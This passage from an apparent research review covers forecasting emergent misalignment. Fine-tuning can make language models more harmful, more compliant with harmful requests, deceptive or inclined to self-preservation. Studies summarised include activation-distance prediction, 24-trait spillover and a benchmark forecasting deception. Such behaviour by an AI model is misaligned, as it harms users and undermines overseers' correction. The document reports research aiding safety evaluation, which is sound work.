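1. Run the original model, before any fine-tuning, on the prompts in the training data, and record its internal activations.
2. Average these activations to find the centre of the training data.
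3. Run the same model on each test question, and measure how far its activations are from that centre.
4. Fine-tune the model, and have another language model score how harmful its answer to each question is.

The test set contained 822 questions, all of which a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, questions closer to the training data got more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. (A rank correlation is 1 when two quantities put the cases in the same order, −1 when they put them in opposite orders, and 0 when there is no relation.)

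The correlation of −0.73 somewhat overstates how well the method predicts. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions with similar distances, which removes much of the noise in single answers. They also report the layer of each network that gave the best correlation, whereas a forecaster would have to choose the layer beforehand. However, the relation held across many layers.

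The format of the training data mattered too. The researchers rewrote bad medical advice as small computer programs, and insecure code as conversations in which a user asks for advice. Although the content was much the same, the code versions led to 52.5 per cent fewer misaligned answers on average than the advice versions. A forecast based only on how harmful the examples were would have missed this difference.

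Distance was less useful for small changes to a question. Adding a few random characters or word fragments to the end of a question could change the harmfulness of the answers a lot, but the correlation with distance was only between −0.06 and −0.12. The researchers did better with a direction in the activations that they had fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores, but this method can be used only after the model has been fine-tuned.

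Li and colleagues also argue that models with emergent misalignment haven't adopted a general evil character. When they asked four models to act evil, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning. But the results varied widely between models. For Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so this test doesn't distinguish emergent misalignment from acting evil in that model.

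### Twenty-four traits

Most work on emergent misalignment follows one kind of bad behaviour. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, an October study, looked at 24 traits together. They included power-seeking, sycophancy and narcissism, but also cooperation, caring about animals and willingness to take risks. The researchers strengthened one trait at a time and measured what happened to the other 23. They call these side effects spillover:

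spillover from A to B = score for B after strengthening A − score for B before.

The researchers strengthened traits in four ways: with a written instruction called a system prompt, with eight examples in the input, by fine-tuning on 50 example answers, and by reinforcement learning with the trait's score as the reward. They used Qwen3.5-9B, its version from before instruction training, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Another language model, GPT-5.6-luna, scored the models' answers from 0 to 100, using at least 100 test questions per trait. The researchers excluded runs that failed to strengthen the intended trait. In the remaining runs, the average spillover onto other traits was typically about a quarter as large as the intended change.

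They then compared ways of forecasting the spillover from fine-tuning. The table gives the rank correlation between each forecast and the measured spillover.

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| Average spillover onto B when the same model is fine-tuned on other traits | 0.58 |
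| Reinforcement learning on the trait, same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, from descriptions of the experiment and traits | about 0.35 |
| The same model after fine-tuning on neutral examples | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's prediction of its own changes | 0.24 |
| Spillover in the opposite direction, from B to A | 0.18 |

Examples in the input worked well for the Qwen model without instruction training (a correlation of 0.67) but poorly for the ordinary version (0.16).

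The third row matters for any forecast because it does not depend on which trait the researchers were trying to strengthen. Fine-tuning shifted each model in a characteristic way whatever the examples were about, so a forecast based only on what the examples teach will miss this shift. Qwen3.5-9B tended to claim more often that it was sentient, refuse fewer harmful requests and show less care for the user. Its average shift had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between it and its earlier version. One interpretation is that almost any further training partly undoes the instruction training.

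Some results also ran against common sense. Fine-tuning on cooperative answers made the models less agreeable, more likely to comply with harmful requests, and more inclined to favour harsher punishment. Forecasts based on human psychology predicted the opposite for all three. Fine-tuning a model to claim that it was sentient strengthened self-preservation.

### Reasoning about cues without a list

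Claude Opus 5.5 made its forecasts under ten sets of instructions. One told it to assume that fine-tuning teaches surface style, such as warmth or hedging, and that scores on other traits change wherever the scoring happens to reward that style. Another told it to assume that the model learns the simplest feature that fits the training examples. These two assumptions are versions of the spurious-correlation and simplicity-bias accounts of image classifiers. The correlations ranged from about 0.21 to 0.35, and no theory was clearly better than letting Claude choose its own method.

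This doesn't refute either account, because Claude had no measurements of availability like those Scimeca and colleagues made for colour and shape. It had to guess which cues the example answers would contain, and how available each would be, from the trait definitions, questions, system prompts and scoring rules.

Example answers also contain cues that their writers didn't intend. Hunter and colleagues note that natural answers rarely express only one trait, since a cooperative reply may also be brief, confident or deferential. In an earlier version of the experiment, they fine-tuned a Llama model on neutral answers written by other language models. The Llama model's traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the answers, with a correlation of 0.90 for one writer and 0.71 for another, but only 0.38 for a third, which was no better than chance. Someone listing the cues in a set of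 examples could easily leave out who wrote them.

The figure of 0.71 means that the three models had similar side effects after learning from the same example answers, so much of the spillover must come from the examples or from something the models share. A better reader of the training data might therefore forecast the spillover more accurately than Claude did. But two of the three models are versions of the same one, which may make the agreement look more general than it is.

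The researchers ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so they can't tell a stable side effect from an accident of the random seed. Noise from the seed probably lowers all the correlations. One language model did all the scoring, although its scores had a correlation of 0.92 with a second model's on a sample of 1,200 answers. Some traits, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, are so closely related that spillover between them is hardly generalization to something new.

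### Reading the data before training

Seeing the training examples is not enough to forecast how a model will generalize. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave language models a description of a target model, 100 examples from a fine-tuning dataset and a definition of a failure such as deception. The language models had to estimate the probability that fine-tuning would make the failure clearly more common. The benchmark has more than 5,000 such questions, covering 17 target models and 32 datasets. The final test used the five most capable target models, with datasets that were not used to develop the forecasters.

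The researchers scored the forecasts by AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen case in which the failure became more common than to a randomly chosen case in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models that forecast their own behaviour did worse than guessing.

Chen and colleagues raised the score to 0.80 by splitting the work. A language model searched the dataset for harmful patterns, and another step rated how consistently the data pushed towards the failure in question and how broadly towards bad behaviour. A simple statistical formula combined these ratings with how often that failure had followed fine-tuning in earlier experiments and how often the target model already gave the bad answer. The formula's weights also came from earlier experiments, and the rating for breadth counted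 most.

Forecasts with an AUROC of 0.80 are useful but far from reliable. They were right 69.7 per cent of the time on a set where the failure became more common in half the cases. The outcomes also came from multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently in conversation.

Mukherjee and colleagues also needed earlier experiments to find their line. When they fitted it to four models and applied it to the fifth, it explained a median of 67 per cent of the variance in unsafe answers and 94 per cent for sycophancy. But they still had to fine-tune the fifth model and measure it in the training field before they could forecast its behaviour elsewhere.

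Anyone who forecasts from the training data by reasoning alone should therefore expect their ranking of the side effects to be only slightly accurate. A correlation of 0.35 is about what Hunter and colleagues got by fine-tuning on neutral examples and assuming that every other dataset would have the same effects. Reasoning is still a good way to decide which traits to test, but a system prompt gives a better first estimate with almost no effort.

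The next step is a trial run, which can reveal changes that a forecast missed. If a company planned to fine-tune a large model on cooperative answers, most people would expect a kinder model, and few would think to check whether it had become more willing to help with harmful requests. Hunter and colleagues saw that change in all three of their models after fine-tuning on only 50 answers.
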